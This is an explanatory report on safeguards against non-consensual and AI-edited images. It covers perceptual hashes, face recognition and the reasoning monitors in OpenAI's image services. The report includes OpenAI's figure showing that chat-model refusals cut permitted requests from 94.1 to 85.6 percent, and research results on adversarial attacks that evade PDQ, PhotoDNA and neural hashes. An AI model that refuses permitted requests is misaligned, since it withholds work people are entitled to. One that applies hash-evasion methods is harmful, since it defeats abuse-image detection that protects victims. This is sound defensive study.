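*Pixelis* (2026), a paper on training a model that works with images, uses a pHash threshold of 8 bits and describes this as common practice. That may be reasonable for cleaning a dataset, where a false match removes one picture, but it would be reckless for checking pictures against a list of abuse images, where a false match does far more harm.

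Longer codes help reduce false matches. When Kazempourradi and colleagues allowed at most one false match in a hundred million comparisons, the 64-bit pHash had no usable threshold, because even accepting only identical codes produced too many false matches.

### When the person stays and the match goes

An AI edit can change most of a picture and leave the person in it intact, as in the Freiburg session. pHash and PDQ encode only the broad areas of light and dark, which are different by the last edit. The woman's face contributes a few pixels at most, and nothing in the hash marks them as a face.

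The opposite error is also possible, because replacing only the face may hardly change the code. In *MONET*, two graphics with the same portrait but different quotations were only 4 bits apart. That example changed the text rather than the face, but both are small details that the shrinking step mostly removes.

A new photograph of the same subject does not match either. Kazempourradi and colleagues tried 1,000 other photographs of listed products, and the perceptual hashes almost never matched them to the listed photographs. This is correct for a test of whether two pictures are the same, but it means that registering one photograph of a person does not help find other photographs of them.

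There is less direct evidence on AI edits. The same researchers made 6,000 edited pictures by changing between 1 and 25 percent of the area, sometimes using a neural network to fill in the changed region. PDQ ranked the right original first for 74.6 percent of them and SSCD for 97.9 percent. However, an original ranked first only counts as a match if its score reaches the threshold. When the edit covered a quarter of the picture, only 33 percent of SSCD's scores were high enough, compared with 99 percent for the smallest edits. The study did not include edits that redraw the whole picture, as the editor did in Freiburg, which would presumably be harder to match.

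A hash list also covers only pictures that someone has already found and added. The fake nudes in Almendralejo were new when the app made them, so no list could have contained them, and no list would have contained the ordinary photographs they came from. Once someone reports a fake, services can recognise copies of it, but the app can make another fake from the same photograph, and that one won't be on the list.

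A hash list is most useful to an image editor when a user uploads a picture. It could stop someone from editing a known abuse image, even with a neutral instruction such as "crop". *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* found that Gemini and GPT usually allowed such instructions on unsafe pictures. A hash list could not stop edits to an unsafe picture that nobody had listed.

### The duty to remove identical copies

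Platforms' duties under US law now depend on what counts as a copy. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose duties for platforms took effect in May 2026, covers NCII, including pictures made or altered with AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these duties. According to the FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, a platform that receives a valid request must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies" of the picture within 48 hours. The person filing the request does not have to report each copy.

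If "identical" means the same file, a cryptographic hash is enough, and the duty doesn't cover re-saved copies. If it means the same picture to a human viewer, the platform needs a perceptual hash and has to choose a threshold. In its letter, the FTC also calls the copies "duplicate photos or videos", which doesn't settle which meaning applies.

The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the Act also does not define "reasonable efforts" or limit how far a platform must go in searching for copies. The firm presumes that a platform that cannot scan its users' content, for instance because of its security design, would not have to weaken that security. In June 2026, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, by the law firm Orrick, still listed the duty to find identical copies as uncertain.

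Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* reports that the FTC encourages platforms to use hashing to stop removed pictures from spreading, and to share hashes with StopNCII or NCMEC where appropriate. However, the FTC does not require this or specify how similar two pictures must be to count as the same.

Suppose a woman reports an intimate picture of herself, and a platform searches for copies with PDQ. The search will find compressed and resized copies but will probably miss one cropped to half its area, although most people would call that the same picture. An AI edit that keeps her face and body but moves her to another room is hardly an identical copy, whether the test is a PDQ match or what most people would call the same picture. The Act may well cover the edit separately as a forgery, but she would have to discover it and file a second request.

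The duty may also not cover an image tool that only returns pictures to the person who asked for them. Orrick describes the covered platforms as websites, apps and services that provide a forum for user-generated content. If the tool doesn't fit that description, the duty would begin only when someone posts the picture elsewhere.

### How easily people can evade a hash

People ordinarily crop or flip a picture without intending to affect its hash. They can also deliberately alter a picture, in ways that are hard to see, so that it no longer matches. Researchers disagree about how well the deployed hashes withstand such changes.

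Madden and colleagues tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash on 100 pictures against black-box attacks, in which the attacker can obtain the hash of any picture but does not know how the algorithm works. They concluded that all three were notably robust. Earlier studies had found the opposite, but they say those studies paid too little attention to how much an attacker could distort the picture, how many attempts the attacker needed, and how far the hash had to change.

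The paper's figures support its conclusion much better for PDQ than for PhotoDNA. The table gives the highest success rate among the attacks tested, with and without a defence that randomly flips some of the hash's bits.

| Hash | Pictures that evaded the hash | With random bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 92% | 27% |
| NeuralHash | 28% | 2% |
| PDQ | 1% | 0% |

The earlier work had reported 90 percent for PhotoDNA, so the two sides barely differ on that hash. They disagree mainly over PDQ, where an earlier study reached 73 percent, but with far more attempts. Whether 1 or 73 percent is the better guide depends on how many attempts a real service would allow.

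The test for success was also strict, since an attack counted only if it changed at least 30 percent of the bits, which for PDQ means 77 of 256. An attack that changed 50 bits would evade a system with a matching threshold of 31 bits but would count as a failure in the study, so the 1 percent figure probably understates the risk.

An attacker learns by watching how the hash responds to small changes, and the random flips make those responses unreliable. But the tested version flips a tenth of the bits, about 26 for PDQ, which would use up most of a 31-bit allowance even if the picture hadn't changed. The operator would have to loosen the threshold and accept more collisions.

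An attacker who knows the algorithm is more successful. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, such attacks evaded PDQ for between 22 and 97 percent of pictures, depending on how much the researchers allowed each picture to change. Meta has published PDQ's code, so real attackers could know the algorithm.

Attackers may also want to make an innocent picture match a listed one. Madden and colleagues required a smaller margin of difference for this, and no attack succeeded against any of the three hashes. Kazempourradi and colleagues succeeded for at most 6 percent of pictures with PDQ, but for up to 100 percent with the neural network that had been best at finding altered copies. Replacing PDQ with that network would therefore catch more cropped copies but also make it easier to frame someone.

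### DualShield

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) presents DualShield, a two-part defence that works with existing neural-network hashes without retraining them.

In the first part, hardening, software makes small changes to a picture before it is published, so that later copies will match it by a wider margin. The second part, smoothing, runs when someone uploads a picture. The system adds random noise to both the upload and the reference picture, compares them, repeats this many times and uses the majority result.

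Smoothing also yields a mathematical guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the comparisons give a match with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no alteration of the upload smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can turn the match into a non-match. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and R measures the total change over all pixels. If 90 percent of the comparisons agree, R is about 1.28σ, and if barely half agree, it is close to zero. The guarantee holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it does not cover crops or rotations.

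Sun and colleagues tested eight hashes on three image collections. White-box attackers know the algorithm and the defence, while black-box attackers cannot access the algorithm's internals. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of copies the hash missed after ordinary edits, each before and after adding DualShield.

| Hash | White-box attacks | Black-box attacks | Missed after ordinary edits |
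|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 100.0 → 20.6 | 35.2 → 4.4 | 0.0 → 7.7 |
| SSCD | 100.0 → 3.3 | 73.1 → 5.9 | 0.5 → 23.6 |
| C-PDNA | 94.2 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.8 → 0.3 |
| C-PDQ | 94.7 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Average of all eight | 98.6 → 11.8 | 20.6 → 1.3 | 0.3 → 6.0 |

The study tested research models called C-PDNA and C-PDQ, not the deployed versions of PhotoDNA and PDQ. C-PDQ's perfect scores are worthless in practice because it matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test, with or without DualShield. Excluding C-PDQ raises the average for white-box attacks after the defence from 11.8 to 13.5 percent. DualShield barely changed the rate of false matches for the other hashes.

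DualShield gave less protection when attackers were allowed to make larger changes. White-box attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time with the smallest changes and 30.8 percent of the time with the largest, which also visibly degraded the picture. DualShield also made some hashes worse at recognizing copies with ordinary edits. SSCD's great advantage over PDQ is that it tolerates crops, but with DualShield it missed many more copies, mainly cropped and rotated ones.

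Hardening can also visibly change the picture. Sun and colleagues' comparison shows differences in texture with two of the hashes, although they call the changes imperceptible. A weaker setting would alter the picture less but also give it less protection.

The larger problem for abuse images is that nobody can harden a picture that an abuser posts first, or one that has been circulating for years. Smoothing could still help, but on its own it reduced the success rate of white-box attacks only to 43.8 percent and of black-box attacks only to 18.0 percent. It also requires noisy versions of the reference picture. A list like StopNCII's receives only a hash, so the victim's device would have to compute many hashes in advance.

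Hardening suits pictures that people publish themselves, such as a woman's portrait on a company website. A service could then recognise altered copies of the portrait more reliably, but it would not recognise a fake nude made from it, because that is a different picture of the same woman.

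## Face embeddings and the idea of the same person

A safeguard needs face recognition software to recognise the same woman in different pictures. The software compares the faces and ignores most of what surrounds them.

### From a photograph to a score

"Facial recognition" is a loose term for a series of separate steps, as Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues point out in *AuraMask* (2026), a study of privacy filters for photographs. The first is detection, in which the software looks for faces and draws a box around each one. If it finds none, it has nothing to compare, however loose the matching threshold.

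The software then aligns the face by locating points such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and turning, scaling and cropping the picture so that those points land in standard positions. This removes some of the changes that defeat a perceptual hash, such as a slight rotation. Cropping the picture beforehand also does little harm, provided the face is still in the frame.

Alignment also gives the face far more weight than a perceptual hash does. In *No Way To Steal My Face*, a study of portrait generators, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) aligned their photographs and cropped them to 224 by 224 pixels, so that the face filled nearly all of each image. But enlarging a tiny face from the back row of a school photograph does not add detail the camera never recorded.

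A neural network then turns the aligned face into an embedding, often a vector of 512 numbers. The information is in the vector's direction, and no single number represents a feature such as the length of the nose or the distance between the eyes. The software compares two faces by the cosine similarity of their vectors.

Many systems instead report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. Two faces with a similarity of 0.7 have a distance of 0.3, and the threshold becomes a maximum instead of a minimum. Lagogiannis and colleagues illustrate their method with a distance threshold of 0.6, which corresponds to a similarity of only 0.4. Mistaking the 0.6 for a similarity would make the rule much stricter.

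If a picture shows several people, the software repeats this process for each face. Because the edit may have moved people around, checking an uploaded photo of five friends against an edited version can take 25 comparisons.

### Training with a margin

A network learns to produce useful face embeddings by training on a large collection of photographs labelled by person. A widely used training method is ArcFace, which Deng, Guo and colleagues introduced in 2019.

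During training, the network keeps a reference direction for every person in the collection. Each photograph's embedding should point close to its own person's direction and away from everyone else's. Let θₐ be the angle between a photograph's embedding and the right person's direction, and θⱼ the angle to the direction of some other person j. ArcFace penalises the network by

L = −log [ exp(s cos(θₐ + m)) / ( exp(s cos(θₐ + m)) + Σⱼ exp(s cos θⱼ) ) ],

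where the sum runs over all the other people and s is a constant that controls how sharply the penalty reacts to differences in angle. The penalty is small when the right person's term is much larger than the others combined.

The margin m makes the training task harder by adding to the angle between an embedding and the right person's direction. Suppose that angle is 40 degrees, and the nearest wrong person's direction is 60 degrees away. Without a margin, the right person scores much higher, with a cosine of 0.77 against 0.50, so training does little to improve the network. A common margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, raises the 40 degrees to 69 and lowers the cosine to 0.36, so the wrong person scores higher. The network then has to bring the embedding within about 31 degrees of the right direction for the right person to score higher. Over millions of photographs, this groups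 each person's embeddings tightly and leaves gaps between the groups.

After training, the developers discard the reference directions and keep only the network, which can compute embeddings for people who were not in the collection. A service can therefore enrol a new person from one photograph without retraining the network.

The network learns to ignore only the kinds of variation that appear in its training images. Oil paintings are missing from those images, and AI-edited faces may be too, depending on when and how the developers assembled the collection.

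### Verification and identification

*Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another paper on privacy protection, defines two ways a system can use embeddings. In verification, the system compares two pictures and declares a match if their similarity reaches the threshold. In identification, it compares one picture with every person in a gallery and returns the identity with the highest similarity.

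Taken literally, the second definition means that a search always returns a name. If a stranger's photograph is compared with a gallery of a thousand actors, one actor will have the highest score, however low it is. A safeguard must therefore also apply a threshold to the best match and return no name when the score is below it. Even with a threshold, a larger gallery creates more chances for a false match.

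An image editor could use verification to check whether the woman in an edited picture is still the woman in the upload, without knowing her name. It could use identification to check whether she is someone who has asked the service not to allow edits of her face.

The result also depends on how many photographs are enrolled and how the system combines their scores. Suppose a new picture of a woman scores 0.72, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.41 against four photographs of her. With a threshold of 0.6, the picture matches if the system uses the highest score, but not if it uses the average, which is 0.54. Using the highest score finds more true matches, but it also makes false matches more likely, because a stranger needs to resemble her in only one of the four photographs.

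### General image embeddings

A safeguard built on a general image network would track something other than a person's identity. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures paired with captions. A caption such as "a woman on a beach" fits many women, so this training did little to teach CLIP to tell them apart, except perhaps for celebrities, whom captions often name. Meta trained DINOv2 on pictures alone, largely by teaching it to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same picture. That training suits it to finding cropped copies, as it did in the product-photograph test.

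Neither kind of training makes similarity depend mainly on who appears in an image. Xiong and colleagues combine CLIP with FaceNet, an older face recognition network. They describe FaceNet as tailored to facial identity and CLIP as capturing the general meaning of a picture.

But a general embedding can still contain a lot of information about a face. One generator in their study, a version of IP-Adapter, takes a person's likeness from a CLIP-based encoder and generates new portraits that face recognition networks rate as fairly similar to the original. Cosine similarity between two CLIP embeddings is a poor measure of that likeness, because background, clothing and style also affect the score.

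### Accuracy in the US government's tests

The best public evidence on the accuracy of face recognition comes from NIST, which runs developers' algorithms on large collections of photographs and updates the results several times a year. It tests verification (1:1) separately from identification (1:N).

In NIST's face verification results from March 2026, a new algorithm from the company Iris ID failed to match 1.08 percent of the pairs of border photographs that showed the same person (its false non-match rate), with a false match rate of one in a million. More than 350 algorithms have entered the test, and this one ranked 112th in the category, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. A company that wants an accurate face matcher therefore has many to choose from.

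NIST also tests harder pairs, such as police mugshots taken at least 12 years apart and visa photographs with the head turned 45 degrees or more. An algorithm can do well on one kind of photograph and less well on another. The latest entry from the company ROC had the fourth-lowest false non-match rate on ordinary mugshots but ranked 14th on photographs with turned heads.

By August 2026, the leading face verification algorithms had become hard to tell apart on the established tests. Singal reported in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (2026) that competition was moving to difficult photographs, differences between demographic groups, and performance in actual use.

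Identification can also be very accurate with good photographs. In February 2023, an algorithm from Idemia correctly matched 99.88 percent of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Since October 2026, new entrants to the identification test have first had to reach a minimum accuracy in verification, as Singal reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026).

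An image service could expect worse results than these, because mugshots, visa photographs and border photographs come from cameras that officials set up to record faces. People upload party snapshots, selfies with beauty filters, and group photographs in which the person of interest is looking at someone else. None of these categories consists of pictures that an AI model has redrawn.

### Differences between demographic groups

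A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups of people. In 2019 NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million pictures of over 8 million people. It found that false match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates often varied by a factor of less than 3. With good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans.

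False non-matches and false matches have different causes, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. False non-matches depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and it records very tall or short people's faces from an awkward angle unless someone adjusts it. Better photography can fix many of these problems. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, because some algorithms give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one demographic group than to pairs from another. This may be because the training data contained too few people from the first group.

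NIST sets one threshold for each algorithm, at which the algorithm falsely matches 3 in 100,000 pairs overall. It then calculates the false match rate separately by region of birth, age group and sex. The two people in each pair have the same sex, age group and region of birth. This makes the test harder than comparing people at random, and more realistic for a safeguard, because a stranger whom software mistakes for an enrolled woman is likely to be another woman of about her age.

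Suppose an algorithm, at a single threshold, falsely matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of photos of different people in one group and 1 in 1,000 in another, a difference at the top of the range that NIST found. For the same number of comparisons, a safeguard that blocks edits of an enrolled person would wrongly block the second group's photos 100 times as often as the first group's.

How much false match rates differ between groups depends heavily on the algorithm. In its identification tests, NIST (2019) found that some algorithms did not produce high rates of false matches in particular groups, and that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. But the title of Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) indicates that group differences persisted in the September 2026 verification results.

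### Whether the match survives generation

Edited faces often remain recognisable to software. Wang and colleagues treat this as a privacy problem, because someone who posts an edited selfie can still be traced by their face. The remaining similarity to the original face could also help a safeguard detect that an edited picture shows an enrolled person.

The October 2026 study by Xiong and colleagues gives more detailed results for systems that draw a new portrait of a person from one or more reference photographs. The study is mainly about a way to protect photographs against such systems, but the researchers also tested unprotected photographs. They took photographs of 50 people from the public VGGFace2 collection, generated portraits with seven systems, and used three recognition networks to compare the portraits with the originals. The table shows the average cosine similarity for unprotected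 photographs.

| Generator | ArcFace | FaceNet | VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniteYou | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Infinite-ID | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| IP-Adapter SDXL Plus Face | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| DreamBooth | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| IP-Adapter | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| PhotoMaker | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| BLIP-Diffusion | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

Scores depend heavily on the generator. On FaceNet's scale, portraits from InfiniteYou average 0.76 and those from PhotoMaker 0.35. Part of the variation may be due to progress, since InfiniteYou dates from 2025 and BLIP-Diffusion from 2023. If so, portraits from current commercial systems may be easier to match than most of those in the table.

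The scores also depend on the recogniser. FaceNet gives the highest average in every row, but it may also give higher scores to pairs of different people, so these averages don't show that it is the best at recognising people. With a threshold of 0.6, the averages of four of the seven generators would pass with FaceNet, two with ArcFace and one with VGG-Face. A threshold chosen for one network therefore shouldn't be reused for another.

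Setting a separate threshold for each network does not solve the problem, because the networks can rank different portraits as the closest match. The researchers repeated the test with 50 high-resolution pictures from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs. PhotoMaker's portraits now averaged 0.69 with ArcFace, the highest of the seven generators, but 0.26 with VGG-Face, the lowest. Its ArcFace score had roughly doubled from the first collection, while its VGG-Face score had fallen slightly. This could be a quirk of one small test, or a generator may preserve the features one network relies on and lose those another uses.

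A safeguard could run several networks and report a match if any of them finds one. This would catch more generated portraits, but it would also add each network's false matches.

To catch the weaker likenesses, an operator has to lower the threshold, which also adds false matches on ordinary photographs. Where an algorithm already confuses people from some groups more often, most of the added false matches are likely to involve people from those groups. The low false match rates in NIST's tests would no longer apply.

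Averages also don't show how much individual portraits vary. If a generator's portraits average a similarity of 0.5, they might all score close to 0.5, or half might be good likenesses at 0.8 and half poor ones at 0.2. With a threshold of 0.6, a safeguard would miss every portrait in the first case but catch the good likenesses in the second. Someone making a deepfake would keep the good likenesses, so averages over all the portraits may understate how well a safeguard would perform against the pictures people share.

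These scores are hard to compare with those that Nair and colleagues measured in edit chains, because they kept the highest score across several photographs of each celebrity. For DreamBooth, which learns a face from several pictures, Xiong and colleagues averaged the similarity to four originals. For the same portrait, the average is lower than the highest score unless all four scores are equal.

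A high score doesn't prove a likeness either. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* describes research that used a similarity threshold to link synthetic faces to real people in the training data. Human reviewers found that some of the matched pictures contained no visible face, and they disagreed about whether the faces in others were similar. The law also sets no score at which a depicted person becomes identifiable.

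Image filters built to protect privacy can also lower match rates, as both Lagogiannis and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues found.

### Likeness matching on platforms

Large platforms already use face matching to find misuse of people's likenesses, but mainly in uploaded material and submitted adverts.

In October 2024 Meta announced it was testing face recognition against scam adverts that use pictures of celebrities. The software runs only when Meta's other systems suspect that an advert is a scam and contains a public figure's picture. It then compares the face with that person's profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram. If the faces match and Meta confirms the scam, it blocks the advert. Meta said it would delete the facial data from the advert after the comparison, whether or not it found a match. It planned to notify the public figures enrolled in the system and let them opt out.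 When it extended the system to the UK and the EU in 2025, it asked public figures there to opt in.

Running the face matcher only on adverts that already seem suspicious reduces the number of comparisons, and therefore of false matches, but it also means that a scam that looks like an ordinary advert is never checked.

In October 2025, YouTube began offering likeness detection to creators in its Partner Program, which shares advertising revenue. A creator enrols with a government identity document and a short video selfie. YouTube then looks for the creator's face in other people's videos and lists possible matches, and the creator decides whether to request removal.

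Besides improving accuracy, the identity check helps protect privacy. Without it, a stalker could enrol a woman's face and have YouTube look for every video in which she appears.

YouTube warned creators that the list might include genuine footage of them, such as clips from their own videos. A face matcher cannot avoid this, because a real clip and a good deepfake both show the same person. Identifying the fake requires a different kind of detector or a person who remembers what they filmed.

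Neither company's announcement gave a false match rate or a false non-match rate. Both systems can tolerate some errors, because on YouTube a creator looks at each match, and Meta blocks a matched advert only if it is also a scam. An image editor that refused a request based on a face match alone would have no second check.

### Who is in the gallery

Even accurate face matching can protect only people who have enrolled. Meta's gallery covers public figures, and YouTube's initially covered creators who earn money on the platform. But a study of the online forum 4chan found that 55.8 percent of the people targeted for nudification, in which software turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, were not celebrities.

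So even a perfect matcher with every celebrity in its gallery would have missed more than half of the targets in that study. The study covered one forum, which may not be typical, but the matcher would also have missed the schoolgirls in Almendralejo, who were not famous and had no reason to enrol their faces anywhere before their classmates used the app.

Someone could enrol her face in a gallery after the first incident. This would offer more than registering a picture with StopNCII, because a face embedding could help a service recognise new fakes made from photographs she has never seen. But the service would have to keep a template of her face, which is more sensitive than the hash of one picture. Enrolment would also help only with services that check the gallery, and the makers of nudification apps have little reason to check it.

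Enrolling everyone in advance would close the gap in principle, but it would require a face database of the whole population, and larger galleries produce more false matches.

Verification within a session does not need a gallery of enrolled faces. An editing service can use the uploaded photograph as the reference and check whether the same person appears in the output. This works for a schoolgirl as well as for an actor. In the hijab case, the service could apply a rule about removing religious dress without learning who the woman is.

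This check needs an upload with a usable face, so it does nothing when a user types a celebrity's name and the model draws the face from what it learned in training. A gallery of public figures is most useful in that case. The check also cannot establish whether the woman in the photograph is the user, a friend who agreed to the edit or a stranger. If the service refused every edit that preserved a face, people could no longer retouch their own selfies.

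## Classifiers and reasoning monitors that judge what a picture shows

A photograph of a street stabbing and a film still of a different stabbing may both break a rule against graphic violence. Neither a perceptual hash nor a face matcher would connect them, because the images and the people in them are different. To treat them alike, a safeguard has to compare each picture with the rule instead of with another picture.

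This kind of sameness depends on who writes the rule. A social network may ban close-ups of wounds that a medical school needs for teaching. If the network relaxes its rule, a picture that used to match no longer does, even though the picture hasn't changed.

### From fixed categories to a written policy

The older tool is a classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into categories its developers chose in advance. They collect thousands of pictures, label each safe or unsafe under their policy, and train the network to reproduce the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that the classifier never receives the policy. It must infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common.

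Such classifiers are fast and need little compute, but changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, note that a detector trained only on sexual imagery cannot be reused to find political extremism or self-harm. Some later systems use CLIP to compare a picture with a short description of forbidden content. An operator can add a category by typing a phrase, but a phrase is too coarse for a rule with exceptions, such as one that bans hate symbols except in news reports and museums.

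A vision-language model, a language model that also accepts pictures, can take the whole policy as text along with a picture and judge whether the picture breaks it. A reasoning monitor also works through the question in writing before it answers. The operator can change the rule by editing the policy text.

OpenAI built a monitor of this kind, called Safety Reasoner, and trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The company often launches a product with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns which risks are real. Adjusting the rules takes less time than retraining a classifier.

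The drawback is that safety reasoning takes a lot of computing power, up to 16 percent of the total in some launches before October 2025. OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to choose what the monitor examines, and sometimes runs the monitor in the background so users don't have to wait.

OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the public version of its monitor, which reasons from a policy. In a text test that counted an answer only if it was right under every policy supplied, the larger public model scored 46.3 percent, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

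### The layers in OpenAI's image service

OpenAI describes its image safeguards in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, a request passes through three checks:

1. Before the request reaches the image model, a language model compares it with the policy and can refuse it.
2. A reasoning monitor examines all the text and pictures that the image tool is about to receive. It also considers the uploaded pictures and the prompt together, to find harmful edits.
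3. The monitor examines the finished picture before the user gets it.

OpenAI's April *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes nearly the same arrangement. The main differences are that trained classifiers made the first check and that the card does not mention analyzing the prompt and upload together.

The April card also shows how a written policy helps when a new risk appears. An expert found that a few of the model's pictures, such as infographics, were accurate enough that they might help a novice make dangerous biological substances. OpenAI wrote an image version of its biology policy and had the existing monitor apply it to inputs and outputs.

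### What the published figures count

For Images 2.0, OpenAI generated pictures from prompts designed to break its rules, then measured how many of the violating pictures each check would have caught. It separately tested thinking mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before making a picture.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
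| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| "Safe output" | 99.1% | 99.2% |

In standard mode, the image check caught 129 violating pictures that the prompt check missed, while the prompt check caught 60 that the image check missed. If their misses were unrelated, both checks would have missed about 20 of the 685 pictures. They both missed 27, so pictures that are hard for one check are somewhat more likely to be hard for the other.

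The last row is a weak measure of how well the checks work, because it counts a picture as safe if it never broke the policy or if a check caught it. In standard mode, 78 percent of pictures never broke the policy. Thinking mode scored slightly higher even though its checks missed 12.5 percent of violating pictures, compared with 3.9 percent in standard mode. OpenAI explains that in thinking mode the model turns many harmful requests into harmless pictures, so there is less to catch. The remaining violations may also be subtler, which would explain why the checks missed more of them.

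Blocking a harmless picture does not lower the safe-output figure, so a service that blocked everything would score 100 percent. Neither 2026 card gives an over-refusal rate, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives one for an earlier image model. On attacks by human testers, letting the chat model refuse requests raised the share of safe outcomes from 95.5 to 97.1 percent. But the share of permitted requests that the system did not refuse fell much further, from 94.1 to 85.6 percent. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, letting the chat model refuse made almost no difference to either figure.

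In the September test, 1.09 percent of prompts got an unsafe picture past the main version's safeguards. On the same prompts, the figure was 1.41 percent for Flare, a faster version of Images 2.5, and 1.64 percent for Images 2.0. OpenAI notes that none of these differences is statistically significant. The equivalent figure for Images 2.0 in the April test was 0.9 percent, so percentages from different cards are not comparable.

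Some of the September categories also contain very few prompts. The share of unsafe pictures about extremism fell from 2.56 percent to zero, but the published percentages are consistent with a sample of 39 prompts, which would make the improvement a single picture.

In the April test, an automated grader used the consensus of ten judgements to decide which pictures broke the policy. Repeating the judgement removes some random errors, but if the grader and the monitor both overlook the same kind of harm, pictures showing that harm appear in the results as safe.

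### Real people and minors in the system cards

Neither 2026 card reports how often the safeguards let a deepfake of a real person through. The September results put fabricated or compromising depictions of real people under "Other", along with religious figures, satire and attempts to trick the system. The main version would have shown an unsafe picture for 1.64 percent of the prompts in that category, but the rate for real people alone could be well above or below that.

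OpenAI tried to prevent its DALL-E models from making any picture of a public figure. In the 2025 addendum, it allowed pictures of adult public figures under the same content rules as edits of uploaded photographs, and let public figures opt out. Whether a picture is acceptable now depends more on what it shows than on who is in it. For example, the policy allows a picture of a politician making a speech but not a sexual picture of the same politician.

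For minors, the 2026 cards mention several additional evaluations but give no separate results. According to the 2025 addendum, OpenAI did not allow edits to uploaded photorealistic pictures of children at launch. It enforced this with a classifier that sorts uploads into three groups: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult and photorealistic child. A picture with both an adult and a child goes in the child group.

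OpenAI's classifier found 97 percent of the photorealistic pictures of children in the test (its recall), and 80 percent of the pictures it flagged as such were correct (its precision). The test included 1,113 of these pictures, so the classifier found about 1,080, missed about 33 and wrongly flagged about 270 others. OpenAI tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so a young-looking woman might be unable to edit her own selfie.

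According to the same addendum, OpenAI checked every upload against hash lists of known CSAM with a tool from the child-protection organisation Thorn, and used Thorn's classifier to look for abuse images that nobody had listed yet.

### SafeEditBench

A written policy is of little use if the model doesn't follow it and instead applies an idea of harm learned in training. In 2026, two research groups tested whether models do this by changing the policy while keeping the picture the same.

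Piao and colleagues built their benchmark, SafeEditBench, from pairs of pictures. They took unsafe pictures from an earlier benchmark and had Google's image editor remove only the harmful part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. The rest of the scene stayed the same, so a model could not use the setting to tell the safe version from the unsafe one. The benchmark is small. The paper gives its size as 128 images in one place and 62 pairs in another.

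Human annotators labelled the pictures under five policies, which Google's Gemini had written. Under the most permissive, L1, none of the test pictures is unsafe. Under the strictest, L5, 59 percent are, including one of a couple embracing. The measure for L2 to L5 is the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

L1 has no unsafe pictures to find, so the researchers used the percentage of correct answers there.

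| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.4 | 0 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only | 44.1 | 20.3 | 35.2 | 70.4 | 64.7 |
| The same, trained on edited pairs | 54.2 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 66.2 |

The existing guardrails Llama Guard and QwenGuard both did worse overall than the general model, which had no special safety training. Llama Guard's perfect score on L1 means little because it labeled almost everything safe.

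The full version of SafeGuard-VL, the researchers' own guardrail, is trained in two stages. The model first learns to describe harmful content in detail, using about 100,000 pictures, because general models tend to leave such details out. It then practises judging pictures under a supplied policy, with reinforcement learning rewarding correct verdicts.

On SafeEditBench, the best version in the table scored 49.4 overall, slightly above the 48.7 of the general model it started from. The version without the edited pairs scored lower than the general model. On L5, a program that called every picture unsafe would have a recall of 100 percent, a precision of 59 percent and an F1 score of about 74, which is higher than any model in the table.

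The method looks much better on UnsafeBench, an older test with one fixed policy, where the full version raised the score from 41.7 to 72.2. SafeGuard-VL also kept its general abilities, which QwenGuard had largely lost. Given a multiple-choice question about how many cars were approaching, QwenGuard produced a safety assessment of the street.

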